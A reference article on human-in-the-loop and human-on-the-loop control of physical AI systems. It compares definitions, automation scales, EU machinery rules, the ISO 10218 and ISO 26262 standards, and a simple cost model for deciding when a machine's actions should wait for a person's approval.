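# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control of physical AI systems

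## What is the difference between a human in the loop and a human on the loop?

Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control are two ways of sharing decisions between a person and a machine that can act by itself. With a human in the loop, the machine cannot carry out a decision until a person contributes to it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by default without a person's input, but a person can stop it or change what it does. Both terms are also used for software that only produces text or scores, but they matter most for physical AI, meaning AI systems whose outputs move a machine in the world, such as a car, a robot arm or a drone, because these machines can cause collisions, which cannot be undone.

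A single car can combine these designs. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) describes a car that changes lane only after the driver confirms the manoeuvre, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The driver is also in the loop for the destination, which the car cannot set or change without human input. The driver is on the loop for routing, because the car picks its own route around traffic and follows it unless the driver overrules it. In an emergency the car brakes on its own, too fast for anyone to stop it, so the driver has no part in the braking at the moment it happens.

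Whether a car has a human in the loop therefore depends on which decision is meant. Driving researchers already divide driving into nested control loops, and *The “Out-of-the-Loop” concept in automated driving* (Merat, Seppelt and colleagues, 2018) separates these loops by time scale. Steering, accelerating and braking take milliseconds to seconds, manoeuvres such as lane changes take seconds to minutes, and navigation takes minutes to hours. In Baum and Laux's example, the human has a different role at each time scale. The time available does not determine that role by itself, because the car waits for the driver's answer before changing lanes but not before choosing a route, which leaves far more time to answer.

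The same ambiguity arises with older weapons. A discussion card for British defence projects, *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, uses the example of the AMRAAM, an air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. The pilot finds a target on the aircraft's radar, judges it hostile and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of airspace, switches on its own radar and computes its own path to the target. A human is in the loop if "the loop" means the decision to launch, but not if it means the guidance. The card also lists people "over", "beside" and "after" the loop, and warns that all these labels mislead unless the speaker defines the loop.

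### What happens if the person does nothing

Baum and Laux, who work at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and the Oxford Internet Institute, define the two terms by the human's causal role in a decision process, not by whether the person stands inside or beside a loop. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that human's contribution. A human is on the loop if the process produces its output unless someone outside it intervenes, and the human can still prevent, modify or override that output or the process itself. They compare the human in the loop to a gate and the human on the loop to a switch. Both definitions concern a machine in operation and leave out the people who designed and trained it.

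The two designs produce different results when the driver looks away and does nothing. Under an approval requirement, an action does not happen unless a person says yes, so the car stays in its lane. A veto only lets the driver stop an action that would otherwise go ahead, so the car changes lane.

A human whose approval is required is still in the loop even if they approve out of habit. A driver may confirm lane changes for months without checking the mirror, but the car still cannot change lanes without the confirmation. Baum and Laux include the word "effectively" in their definition to cover such cases. The human is also in the loop when a machine plans an entire manoeuvre before anyone sees it, provided the manoeuvre takes effect only after the human approves it.

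"In the loop" describes how the system is built and doesn't guarantee that the person exercises good judgement. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is systematically prepared to monitor a machine consciously and to intervene, and who can substantially reduce its risks by doing so. A person who approves everything by reflex doesn't meet this definition. They argue that a well-prepared person on the loop may give better protection than one in the loop who only goes through the motions, and that this affects the legal duties of oversight. Their argument is conceptual, and it leaves open how often people in the loop fail to provide effective oversight.

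A supervisor who watches a vehicle for an hour without touching the controls contributes nothing, in the causal sense, to its turns and stops, because they would all have happened anyway. Baum and Laux argue that the supervisor still changed what would have happened if something had gone wrong, by being ready to prevent a defective manoeuvre. An alert supervisor therefore provides protection that a sleeping one does not, even if the vehicle follows exactly the same path in both cases.

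When a supervisor on the loop intervenes, the difference between the roles disappears for that outcome. If a driver overrules the route and sends the car down a side street, the car is there because of the driver, just as it would be if it had needed the driver's approval. A person in the loop is necessary for every output, while a person on the loop is necessary only for the outputs they change. The two designs can therefore look alike to anyone who studies only the interventions.

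One person often holds both roles. The driver who confirms lane changes takes part in the car's decisions and is also supposed to supervise the car from outside that process. Confirming keeps the driver engaged, but the driver may lose the critical distance that supervision requires. Where no second person is available, Baum and Laux suggest that others in the organisation review patterns across many decisions, and that designers build in signals that show when the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. They regard both measures only as ways to reduce the conflict between the roles.

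A person's causal position also doesn't determine whether their judgement is independent of the machine's. Baum and Laux ask whether the person could have reached the same judgement by other means. Someone who supervises warehouse robots through camera feeds can form a separate view of what the robots are doing. A surgeon whose augmented-reality display marks tissue boundaries classified by an AI system perceives the patient partly through that system. The surgeon could not have reached the same judgement by other means, even though the operation depends on the surgeon.

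### Correcting a machine during the action, afterwards or in advance

Baum and Laux describe three forms of on-the-loop control, which differ in when the person acts. In synchronous control, a person watches the machine at work and can intervene immediately, as the driver can with the route. In asynchronous control, a person reviews daily logs or a weekly audit, then adjusts settings or orders retraining. This corrects later journeys but not the one already logged. In anticipatory control, a person sets limits before the machine acts and need not watch it.

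Baum and Laux count a review as synchronous, rather than asynchronous, if the reviewer can still stop a decision before it takes effect, however long the delay. Their example is a system that releases its decisions only after a batch review, which is awkwardly close to a mandatory sign-off. By their definitions, the reviewer is on the loop only if the system releases the batch when the reviewer does nothing.

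A driver cannot intervene in emergency braking itself but may have anticipatory control over it, by adjusting how sensitive the system is or at what distance it triggers, perhaps within a range set by law. Because every design choice limits what a machine later does, Baum and Laux set conditions that distinguish this kind of control from ordinary engineering. The limits must apply to a machine already in service and suit a particular setting, and, most importantly, a person must be able to inspect the machine's behaviour and revise them. An owner who can change the braking threshold after a month of false alarms therefore has control, whereas a threshold that the factory fixes for the life of the car is part of the design.

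When someone gives advance authorisation, a single permission for a trip or a class of manoeuvres, their role depends on which decision is being described. Suppose a driver permits automatic lane changes at the start of a motorway journey. The driver is a gate for the decision about whether the car may change lanes on that trip, because the car could not do so without permission. For a particular lane change, the driver has only shaped the decision beforehand, and is on the loop in real time if the car leaves a chance to cancel. Both descriptions are correct, and a manufacturer who says that the driver "approved" a lane change may mean either.

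Only synchronous control can change an action already under way. Baum and Laux say that anticipatory control addresses whether the range of permitted decisions is suitable, and they expect it to remain workable where a machine acts too fast for anyone to react. They leave developing the idea to further work. One difficulty is that limits set in advance protect people only in situations that somebody thought of or that a cautious general limit happens to cover.

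### The ten-level scale and the step from approval to veto

Long before this classification, engineers had a finer one, a scale of ten levels of automation. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank developed it in the 1970s as part of research on supervisory control, the study of how people direct and monitor partly autonomous machines. Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published a widely cited version in 2000.

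At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 2 it offers a full set of options, at level 3 a narrower selection, and at level 4 a single suggestion, but the person still has to act. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto the suggestion before carrying it out. At level 7 it acts first and always informs the person afterwards. At level 8 it informs the person only on request, and at level 9 only when its program selects something to report. At level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

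Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens also applied the scale separately to gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine can therefore be highly automated in gathering information and still leave the choice of action to a person.

Baum and Laux criticise the scale for presenting the move from level 5 to level 6 as just another increase in machine authority. They argue that the person's role changes in kind at that point, from what they call a gate to what they call a switch. A level 5 car proposes overtaking and then waits indefinitely for the driver's approval. A level 6 car makes the same proposal but pulls out a few seconds later unless the driver objects. UN Regulation 171, an international rule on driver assistance, makes a similar distinction between manoeuvres the driver confirms and those the driver is only notified about.

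The two cars may behave identically on every trip if the driver is attentive and the veto window is long. They behave differently when the driver is distracted, has misread the display or needs more time than the window allows. The scale does not account for the length of the window, although a person is much more likely to manage a veto in ten seconds than in half a second.

### How much the person's answer can change

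Baum and Laux distinguish systems by whether the machine needs a person, but not by how much that person can affect the result. A classification from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a step-by-step procedure can solve, partly describes that effect. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) model the machine as an "oracle machine", a procedure that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. The person is the outside source, and the model does not require them to be correct or consistent.

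The key notion is a "real query". A question to the person is real only if its possible answers lead to different sets of possible outputs. An emergency stop does not count as an output, because it ends the process with no result. Whether a question is real can depend on the other questions asked. In Chiodo and colleagues' example, a machine tries to guess a whole number n, the sum of two unknown whole numbers m and k. Learning whether m is even rules out no value of n. Learning whether k is even as well reveals whether n is even, so the second question is real, but only because the machine asked the first.

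From this they derive three classes:

- Trivial monitoring: the machine asks no real query, and the person can only let it finish or stop it. Mathematically the machine computes a total function, one that gives an output for every input, and the person does not affect that function.
- Endpoint action: the machine asks exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer is the output. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a procedure consults its oracle once and halts.
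- Involved interaction: the machine asks several real queries, with no fixed limit on their number. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a procedure may consult its oracle again and again.

A route planner can work in any of these ways. In trivial monitoring, the driver enters a start and a destination, and the planner shows one route, which the driver takes or ignores. In an endpoint action, the planner shows several routes, perhaps the fastest, the most economical and one with regular fuel stops, and the driver chooses one. In an involved interaction, the driver enters only that they want to visit a sibling. The planner responds with a question about when they want to travel, then perhaps about what they need to bring and who else is coming, and each answer affects the next question. The result may be a route, or advice to take the train or go another day.

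The boundary between one final choice and a longer consultation is partly practical. Chiodo and colleagues point out that a planner that asks the driver a fixed set of 20 yes-or-no questions could in principle offer a single list of options instead. The two designs are closely related mathematically, but no driver could use the list, because it would have 2²⁰ entries, a little over a million.

These classes do not line up with the distinction between in the loop and on the loop. Chiodo and colleagues treat an unrequested intervention the same way as an answer to a question, because both have the same effect on the computation. They match trivial monitoring to a human on the loop who can only stop the process. But if a car will not set off until the driver accepts the single route on the screen, that driver is in the loop by Baum and Laux's definition. A driver who can replace the car's route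 with any other is on the loop, yet has far more influence over where the car goes than the driver who can only accept or refuse. A buyer or regulator who knows only that a design has a human in the loop therefore knows little about how much that human decides.

Chiodo and colleagues favour involved interaction because it lets a person of given ability help solve the widest range of problems, and because each real query exposes a step in an otherwise opaque process. Their case is persuasive for planning a trip, when the driver has minutes to spare, but it applies poorly to a lane change in moving traffic, where every question uses up some of the seconds in which the answer would be useful. They acknowledge that people do not behave like abstract oracles, and they count insufficient reaction time among the ways such arrangements fail. They also warn that it can be hard to tell which class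 a real system belongs to, because a machine might ask many questions and ignore the answers.

### Where the terms came from

The "loop" was originally a control loop, in which a controller senses the state of a system, acts on it and senses the result. Merat and colleagues trace one of the earliest uses of "out of the loop" to a 1972 patent by Willard Meilander of Goodyear Aerospace, which describes a computer directing aircraft without the human controller taking part. Studies of pilots in the following decade used the idea to explain why people whom automation had removed from manual control were slower to notice that the aircraft's handling had changed.

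*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the current usage of "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation, the term refers to a person who must prevent unintended harm. In autonomous weapons, it refers to a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, to a person whose feedback trains the system. A robotics company that advertises a human in the loop could mean any of these, including a worker who labels camera images and has no power over a robot in motion.

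The military did much to popularize the term "on the loop". The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force UAS Flight Plan* of 2009, a long-range plan for drones, predicted that humans would increasingly be "on the loop", monitoring the execution of certain decisions. The loop here is the OODA loop, a military model of decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. The planners expected technology to shorten the cycle to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047, while people would still be able to override the system instantaneously. No one can override a decision within a microsecond, so a person could affect only the rest of the mission. Under the plan, commanders would also set the degree of autonomy by type and phase of mission, much as they set rules of engagement for troops, which is closer to anticipatory control. The U.S. Air Force's *RPA Vector* replaced the plan in 2014, but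 the phrase remained in use.

*Losing Humanity* (2012), a report against autonomous weapons by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, brought a three-part version of the distinction to a wider public. In-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. On-the-loop weapons do so under an operator who can override them, and out-of-the-loop weapons do so without any human input. A follow-up briefing by Human Rights Watch (2013) matched on-the-loop weapons to the Pentagon's term "human-supervised autonomous weapon system".

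Human Rights Watch classed a weapon as fully autonomous, even with a human nominally on the loop, if the supervision was too limited to make a difference. It classed the C-RAM, an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, as automatic, a step short of full autonomy, but reported doubts about how effectively people supervise such systems. A US Army publication stated that an operator certifies each target, which would put the operator in the loop. The military analyst Peter W. Singer described the same operator as having only a veto, with half a second to use it and little inclination to challenge the machine, which would put the operator on the loop. On either account, the operator has almost no time to think.

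In Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021), Kobi Leins and Anja Kaspersen argue that policymakers adopted the newer phrase to move people further from the systems they supervise. Their short essay cites no documents showing that motive, and the Air Force planners gave speed as their reason. The 2009 plan does, however, move people from making decisions to monitoring them. Leins and Kaspersen also describe the original human "in the loop" as someone who could halt the system, which Baum and Laux call being "on the loop".

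### How driving researchers use the terms

In research on automated driving, "on the loop" describes what the driver is doing. Merat and colleagues, a group of academics, government researchers and carmakers' staff, define a driver in the loop as one who physically controls the vehicle and monitors the driving situation. A driver on the loop monitors the situation without physically controlling the vehicle. A driver who does not monitor is out of the loop, even while physically controlling the vehicle. Monitoring means understanding how the situation is likely to develop, not just facing the road. The group regards the three conditions as points on a continuum.

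The two sets of definitions can classify the same driver differently. A driver who lets the car steer, watches the traffic and confirms each lane change is on the loop by Merat and colleagues' definition, but in the loop for lane changes by Baum and Laux's. Merat and colleagues would also count a driver who steers while reading a message as out of the loop, even though the car's path depends entirely on that driver. Baum and Laux's terms suit questions about design, such as whether the car can act without consent. Merat and colleagues' terms suit questions about the driver's readiness, which can change within a minute.

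The car industry's usual scale for driving automation comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body, and runs from level 0 to level 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. At level 3, the automated system watches the road under specified conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At level 4, no one in the car has to watch the road or stand ready while the system operates within its specified conditions, because it can bring the car to a state of acceptably low risk without human help.

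The SAE levels do not specify who approves a manoeuvre. A level 2 car may or may not wait for the driver's confirmation before changing lane, and the driver has the same duty to watch either way. A level 3 system is designed to take the driver out of the loop, as Merat and colleagues use the term, though they discuss this role without using the SAE number. They caution that the driver may in practice have to keep monitoring to be ready for a request to take over.

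## Which physical decisions should wait for a person's approval?

Whether a machine's action should wait for a person's approval usually depends on five things: how severe the harm could be, whether anyone can undo it, how much time there is to decide, whether the machine can wait safely, and whether the person knows something the machine does not.

Severity matters because waiting for approval delays a trivial action about as much as a deadly one. A crane that swings a steel beam over a walkway can kill someone, so a short wait for approval from a person who can see the walkway is a small burden by comparison. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, the European Commission must consider several factors when it decides which kinds of machine need stricter checks before sale. These include how severe an injury could be, how many people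 are at risk, how often and how long they face the hazard, and what chance they have of avoiding it. The Commission uses these factors to classify products, but a designer can also apply them to a single action, such as a crane's next lift.

The checklist treats reversibility as part of severity, but it should be considered separately when deciding what needs approval, because errors that someone can correct afterwards are less important to catch beforehand. A warehouse robot that puts a box on the wrong shelf can retrieve it. But a person should confirm the drilling position before a construction robot starts, because the robot can't undo a hole in a gas pipe.

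The time budget is the time between the first sign of a problem and the last moment when a person can still prevent harm. When a child steps into the road, a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres for every second its driver spends reading a question on a screen. The possibility of severe and permanent injury would normally favour asking for a person's approval, but here the car has to brake by itself because asking would use up the distance it needs for braking.

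Waiting for approval can also be dangerous even when the task isn't urgent. A delivery robot can wait at the kerb for a minute while someone checks through its cameras that the road is clear, but if it stops to ask halfway across, it is standing in traffic. It should therefore request approval before it starts to cross.

An approver helps most when they have information that the machine lacks. A technician about to restart a robot may know that a colleague is still behind a cabinet where no sensor reaches. An approver who sees only the machine's camera picture, with the machine's labels on it, adds much less. European Union rules rely on the operator's knowledge. The operator must be able to make sure from each control position that nobody is in the danger zone, unless the controls prevent a start while someone is there. If neither is feasible, the machine must give a warning, and the people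 exposed must have time to leave or to prevent the start.

### A simple model of the choice

The trade-off fits into a small model, which is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature. It compares an approval requirement with supervision by a person who watches and can stop the machine. For each action that the machine proposes:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong
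- L is the loss if a wrong action goes ahead
- c is the cost of waiting for approval
- d is the chance that an approver catches a wrong action
- v is the chance that a watching supervisor stops a wrong action in time

With approval, the expected loss per action is p(1 − d)L + c. With supervision it is p(1 − v)L. Approval is therefore the better design when

p(d − v)L > c

Suppose that one action in 1,000 is wrong, that a wrong action costs 1,000,000, and that the approver catches 90% of errors while the supervisor stops 50%. Compared with supervision, approval then saves an average of 0.001 × (0.9 − 0.5) × 1,000,000 = 400 per action, so it is worth having if each wait costs less than 400.

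All five considerations enter the formula. Severe or irreversible harm raises L, and private knowledge raises d. A short time budget lowers v because the supervisor has less time to react, and it can raise c because harm may occur during the wait. In emergency braking, waiting causes the collision, so c is about as large as L and even a perfect approver would make things worse.

The result depends heavily on the gap between d and v, which designers rarely know. If the approver catches 60% of errors instead of 90%, the limit on the cost of waiting falls from 400 to 100. If the approver catches no more errors than the supervisor would, no wait is justified. L and c must also be in the same unit, so anyone who uses the formula to weigh delays against deaths has to put a price on a death.

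So far the approver makes only one kind of mistake. Approvers also refuse actions that were correct, and each refusal has a cost, such as a missed exit or an idle production line. Let r be the chance that the approver refuses a correct action and K the cost of doing so. Approval is then better only when

p(d − v)L > c + (1 − p)rK

If K is 5,000 and the approver wrongly refuses 2% of correct actions, the extra term is about 100, and approval is worthwhile only if the loss from waiting is less than about 300, down from the original 400. At a refusal rate of 8%, that limit is close to zero. At 10%, approval is the worse design even if waiting causes no loss.

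Small refusal rates matter this much because nearly all the proposals are correct. At 2%, the approver wrongly refuses about 20 of every 1,000 actions and rightly refuses 0.9, so more than nine in ten refusals are mistakes. An approver who learns this may start approving everything, which lowers r but also d. Supervisors also halt some correct actions. If they do so as often as the approver refuses them, and each halt does as much harm as a refusal, the extra term disappears. But interrupting a lane change halfway through may well do more harm than refusing it before it starts, which would favour requiring approval.

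### Enabling switches, hold-to-run controls and emergency stops

Industrial machinery has these principles built into its hardware. A technician teaching a robot new movements often has to stand within its reach, holding a control panel with a three-position enabling switch in the grip. The robot cannot move when the switch is released. Light pressure holds the switch in its middle position and permits movement, which the technician commands with a separate control. A hard squeeze stops the robot again. The third position is needed because a frightened person may clench their hand instead of letting go, and either reaction has to stop the robot.

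The current standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218:2025, combines this switch with a speed limit. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the relevant standards committees, lists a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second among the mandatory functions. At that speed, the arm travels no more than 25 centimetres if a person takes one second to react. Slower movement gives the technician more time, and so a better chance, to stop an error.

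A hold-to-run control moves a machine only while a person keeps operating it, so releasing the control withdraws approval. The European Union requires this type of control for self-propelled machines that a driver controls on foot, and their speed must suit walking pace. It also requires sustained action on the control when someone has to run a machine with a guard open or a protective device disabled. In that mode, the machine must lock out all other modes, allow hazardous functions only at reduced risk, and must not move in response to anything a person does to its sensors. If a manufacturer cannot meet all these conditions at once, it must make the work area safe in some other way.

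An emergency stop gives a person a veto over a machine that otherwise keeps running. Under the Machinery Regulation, the stop command must stay in force until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must only allow the machine to be restarted, not restart it. Restarting normally requires a person's approval, given as a separate start command.

The European Union treats emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards, not a substitute for them. They cover what the automatic protection misses, but only if someone is near enough to press the button. The default reliability targets in ISO 10218 fit that role. According to IBF Solutions, the emergency stop needs performance level c, on a scale that rises from a to e. The enabling function needs the stricter level d, as do protective stops, which devices such as light curtains trigger automatically.

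Designers also have to decide what a machine does when no one responds. Remote-controlled machinery must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if the machine receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or gets no validation signal within a specified time. The time limit protects people when a radio link breaks, but it may not protect them if the driver falls asleep while the handset keeps transmitting, unless the signal depends on something the driver does.

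### When stopping is itself dangerous

A stop button protects people only if the machine is safe once stopped. A crane that loses power to its gripper may drop the load. A robot arm that has trapped a hand against a table keeps pressing if it freezes in place. A car that stops in the fast lane of a motorway can cause a worse crash than the one it avoided.

These machines need a safe state, a condition they can enter without human help and in which the risk is acceptably low. A saw can usually reach it by stopping, but the car may have to keep driving until it can stop on the hard shoulder.

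The European Union's machinery rules make some allowance for this. They do not require an emergency stop where it would not reduce the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not enable the special measures needed to deal with the danger. Where stopping is not enough, the emergency stop must trigger protective movements, which could include parting rollers to release an arm. No part of a machine or piece it holds may fall when the power or network fails. The general rules on stop controls do not apply to the travel of mobile machinery, which must meet separate braking requirements, including an independent emergency brake control where safety requires one.

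ISO 10218:2025 now requires a "normal stop" for situations such as the end of a shift. This stop must halt the robot safely without releasing its load. IBF Solutions says this should reduce misuse of the emergency stop.

Physical limits apply whether a person or the machine gives the command. Exponent (2026), an engineering consultancy that sells advice of this kind, points out that no vehicle can brake faster than its speed, mass, tyre grip and road allow. It recommends that developers set limits on speed, force and stopping distance in advance, and have the machine move to a predefined safe state as it approaches those limits.

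The case for approval is also stronger when stopping a moving machine is dangerous, because a refusal comes before the machine has moved, when standing still is usually harmless. Suppose that every successful intervention by the supervisor prevents the loss of 1,000,000 but causes damage of 300,000 because the machine halts in a bad place. If the other numbers stay the same and there are no wrongful refusals, approval is worth a wait of up to 550 instead of 400.

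### What ISO 10218:2025 requires

The first part of ISO 10218 covers the robot as an incomplete machine, and the second covers the finished application and the cell around it. New editions of both replaced the 2011 editions in February 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that the new first part requires more than 20 safety functions, up from only a few. The second part sets a default reliability level for each function it lists, and a designer may depart from a default after a more thorough risk assessment.

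The standard relies mainly on limits and sensors that work whether or not anyone is paying attention, even where people and robots share a space without a fence. IBF Solutions explains that it covers three kinds of collaboration. In the first, a person guides the arm by hand. In the second, the robot monitors its speed and its distance from people. In the third, the robot may touch people, but the pressure and force must stay below limits meant to prevent injury. These limits differ between a clamped hand, which cannot escape, and an upper arm that the robot only pushes aside. People decide beforehand how hard the robot may hit someone, and nobody approves each movement.

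The first part of the standard excludes medical, military, service and consumer robots (ISO, 2025), so it does not cover a domestic robot even if its arm resembles a factory arm. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* notes that designers can still apply the safety principles to the excluded robots.

The standard gained legal weight in Europe on 7 September 2026, when the Official Journal listed it under the older Machinery Directive. A robot whose manufacturer follows the standard is now presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. But the Machinery Regulation will replace the Directive on 20 January 2027. According to *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026), from a meeting on EU machinery rules, the Commission was still preparing its first decision on standards under the Regulation in April 2026.

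### What the Machinery Regulation requires of supervisors

The Machinery Regulation excludes ordinary road vehicles, so it does not govern driver assistance in cars. It also excludes weapons and machinery built specially for military or police use. It does cover driverless carriers in factories and warehouses as autonomous mobile machinery, meaning mobile machinery that has a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions in its area of travel and work without permanent interaction from an operator.

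Where relevant, such a machine must have a "supervisory function", which the Regulation defines as remote surveillance that is not permanent. The function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that require intervention. The supervisor can order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. If the function is not active, the machine must not be able to operate.

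This arrangement puts the supervisor on the loop for each movement, since the machine travels without waiting for approval. The rule about an inactive function resembles a weak enabling switch for the whole machine, because it guarantees a working connection but not an attentive supervisor. The European Union tells designers to avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which fits a supervisor who responds to alerts better than one who watches a screen continuously.

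The machine's control system must also perform the safety functions without the supervisor, even when it carries out a remote order. The machine must move inside a protected enclosure, or detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. Ordering a start therefore does not switch off the obstacle detection.

Under these rules, the function may allow remote orders only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective devices are operational. This makes sense for start commands, but read literally it also applies to stop commands, so a supervisor whose video feed fails would be unable to stop the machine remotely when they most need to. The official guide to the Regulation may clear this up. IBF Solutions reports that one of the guide's drafting groups deals with autonomous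 mobile machines, and the guide was still in progress in April 2026.

Machines whose behaviour evolves through learning must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at any time to keep them safe. Both rules come close to what Baum and Laux call anticipatory control. When a safety function relies on such machine learning, an independent body must assess it before sale.

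The rules on AI in machinery are still changing. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), called the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed machinery from the products to which the AI Act's detailed high-risk requirements apply directly. The Commission must now add corresponding requirements, including those on human oversight, to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the effect will depend on what the Commission writes, and that the existing safety requirements apply in full in the meantime. From January 2027 until the new requirements are in place, manufacturers can work from the supervisory function and the general safety rules, but will have no specific text on how people should oversee AI in machines.

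### Starting with approval and relaxing to supervision

Many developers plan to require approval while a machine is new and switch to supervision as confidence grows. The model gives the error rate at which to switch. If waiting costs 40 per action and the other numbers are the same as in the first example, supervision becomes the better design once fewer than one action in 10,000 is wrong.

The approval period can provide some of the evidence. The operator should log every proposal, the approver's answer, and an independent reviewer's later judgment of whether that answer was right. These records yield estimates of p, d and the rate of wrongful refusals. Counting accidents is not enough, because the count leaves out those the approver prevented, which could happen once approval is no longer required.

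The log contains almost no data on v, because nobody has yet had to stop the machine in the middle of an action. To estimate v, testers need a separate trial, in simulation or in a closed test area, where they plant errors and measure how many the supervisors stop in time. Planted errors are also useful during the approval period, because a falling refusal rate may mean either that the machine has improved or that the approver has stopped checking. The two look the same in the log until the approver approves a planted error.

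Even an error-free record leaves the true error rate uncertain. After n actions without an error, the error rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, assuming the actions are independent and conditions don't change. To show at that confidence level that fewer than one action in 10,000 is wrong, the machine needs about 30,000 actions without an error. If it makes one error, it needs about 47,000 actions in total.

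For severe failures, the operating time needed to demonstrate a low enough failure rate soon becomes impractical. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) mention a software architect for driver assistance who aims for a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. Demonstrating that rate from experience alone would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for a fleet of 1,000 machines running day and night. Most of the evidence for such a rate therefore has to come from elsewhere, such as redundant hardware, fault analysis and tests of rare situations.

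A good record can also lack the errors that account for most of the risk. For example, a machine might make a minor error costing 1,000 in one action out of 1,000, and a severe error costing 10,000,000 in one action out of 100,000. The minor errors cost 1 per action on average and the severe ones 100, yet a record of 10,000 actions has a 90% chance of containing no severe error. With the same detection rates as before, someone who relied on such a record would conclude that approval is worth a wait costing at most 0.40, when the true figure is about 40.

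These limits undermine the idea that every machine should naturally progress from approval to supervision, though they do not show that approval should be permanent. Bosch and colleagues interviewed eighteen senior practitioners about generative AI in software engineering, and concluded that more autonomy is not inherently better and that organisations do not follow a single path towards it. They propose, as a hypothesis for others to test, that an AI system's authority should match the safeguards around it. Their evidence comes from software work, where a reviewer can often reject a change before anyone uses it, so it offers only a caution for moving machines. Exponent similarly argues that physical AI needs more validation, fallback design and monitoring as automation increases, and that a less automated machine with a narrow role may be the more practical choice.

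Moving from approval to supervision is easier to justify for one class of action at a time. Exponent describes a mobile robot that its developers have validated for mapped warehouse aisles but not for loading docks. A good record in the aisles could support supervision there, while the robot still waits for approval at the dock, where drivers and pallets move less predictably. A software update or a new floor layout weakens that record, because the robot or its surroundings have changed. The operator should therefore write down which events bring the approval requirement back, and do so before anyone gets used to working without it.

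## When may engineers count on a person to step in?

Before a product enters service, safety engineers have to estimate the chance that a person watching it will stop a wrong action in time. They use the word "credit" for the protection they expect from a person, an alarm or a valve. Carmakers and the operators of chemical and nuclear plants all limit the credit they give a person, because people miss things and may not act in time.

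### Cars: the share of drivers who could avoid the harm

ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for failures of electrical and electronic systems, uses controllability to limit how far engineers may rely on a person. Controllability is the probability that the people involved, including other road users such as pedestrians, can avoid harm once a hazardous condition occurs. The 2018 edition sorts hazardous situations into four controllability classes. Engineers combine the class with the severity of the possible injury and how often the driving situation arises to get an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, from A to D. This level determines how rigorously they must design and test the system. The last column below gives the level for a failure that could kill someone in a common driving situation.

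| Class | People assumed able to avoid harm | Resulting level |
|---|---|---|
| C0, controllable in general | Practically everyone | None |
| C1, simply controllable | 99% or more | B |
| C2, normally controllable | 90% to 99% | C |
| C3, difficult to control or uncontrollable | Less than 90% | D |

The standard gives an unexpected increase in radio volume as an example of C0 and brake failure as an example of C3. The target for random hardware failures is fewer than 10⁻⁸ per hour at level D and fewer than 10⁻⁷ at level C. The looser target makes sense if nine in ten drivers avoid harm, because then only one failure in ten hurts someone, and 10⁻⁷ × 0.1 = 10⁻⁸. In class C3, the target is not loosened to account for drivers who avoid harm, even if eight in ten would do so.

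Proving that a failure belongs in a class is harder than assigning it to one. For C2, ISO 26262 accepts a test in which all 20 valid runs succeed. That result shows with 95% confidence that about 85% of drivers would cope, less than the 90% that defines the class. Showing 90% at the same confidence takes 29 drivers without a failure, and showing 99% takes 299. The standard acknowledges that a test large enough for C1 may not be feasible, so engineers usually have to support that class with other arguments.

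The standard also assumes a driver who is fit to drive, holds a licence and obeys the law. Such a driver may still not be ready to correct a car that has been steering itself for an hour. In the University of York doctoral thesis *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) argues that automation challenges the use of human control as a main defence against hazards, and that engineers need to extend controllability to tasks the driver and the car share.

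Suppose 95% of drivers can correct a certain steering fault while they hold the wheel, which puts the fault in C2. If the maker then adds a hands-free function and only 80% of drivers react in time, the same fault belongs in C3, and the steering may have to meet level D even though its hardware is the same. UN Regulation 171 also requires driver assistance systems to be controllable, but a class assigned to an older model may not apply to a newer one in which the driver does less.

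### Process plants: one failure in ten

Many chemical plants rely on operators to respond to alarms, for example by closing a valve when a tank is nearly full. To work out how much this helps, engineers estimate how often a dangerous event would start and multiply that rate by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard for safety instrumentation, lets engineers credit a safeguard in the plant's ordinary control system, which includes most alarms, with at most a tenfold reduction in risk. Engineers therefore usually assume a failure probability of at least about 0.1 for an operator's response to such an alarm.

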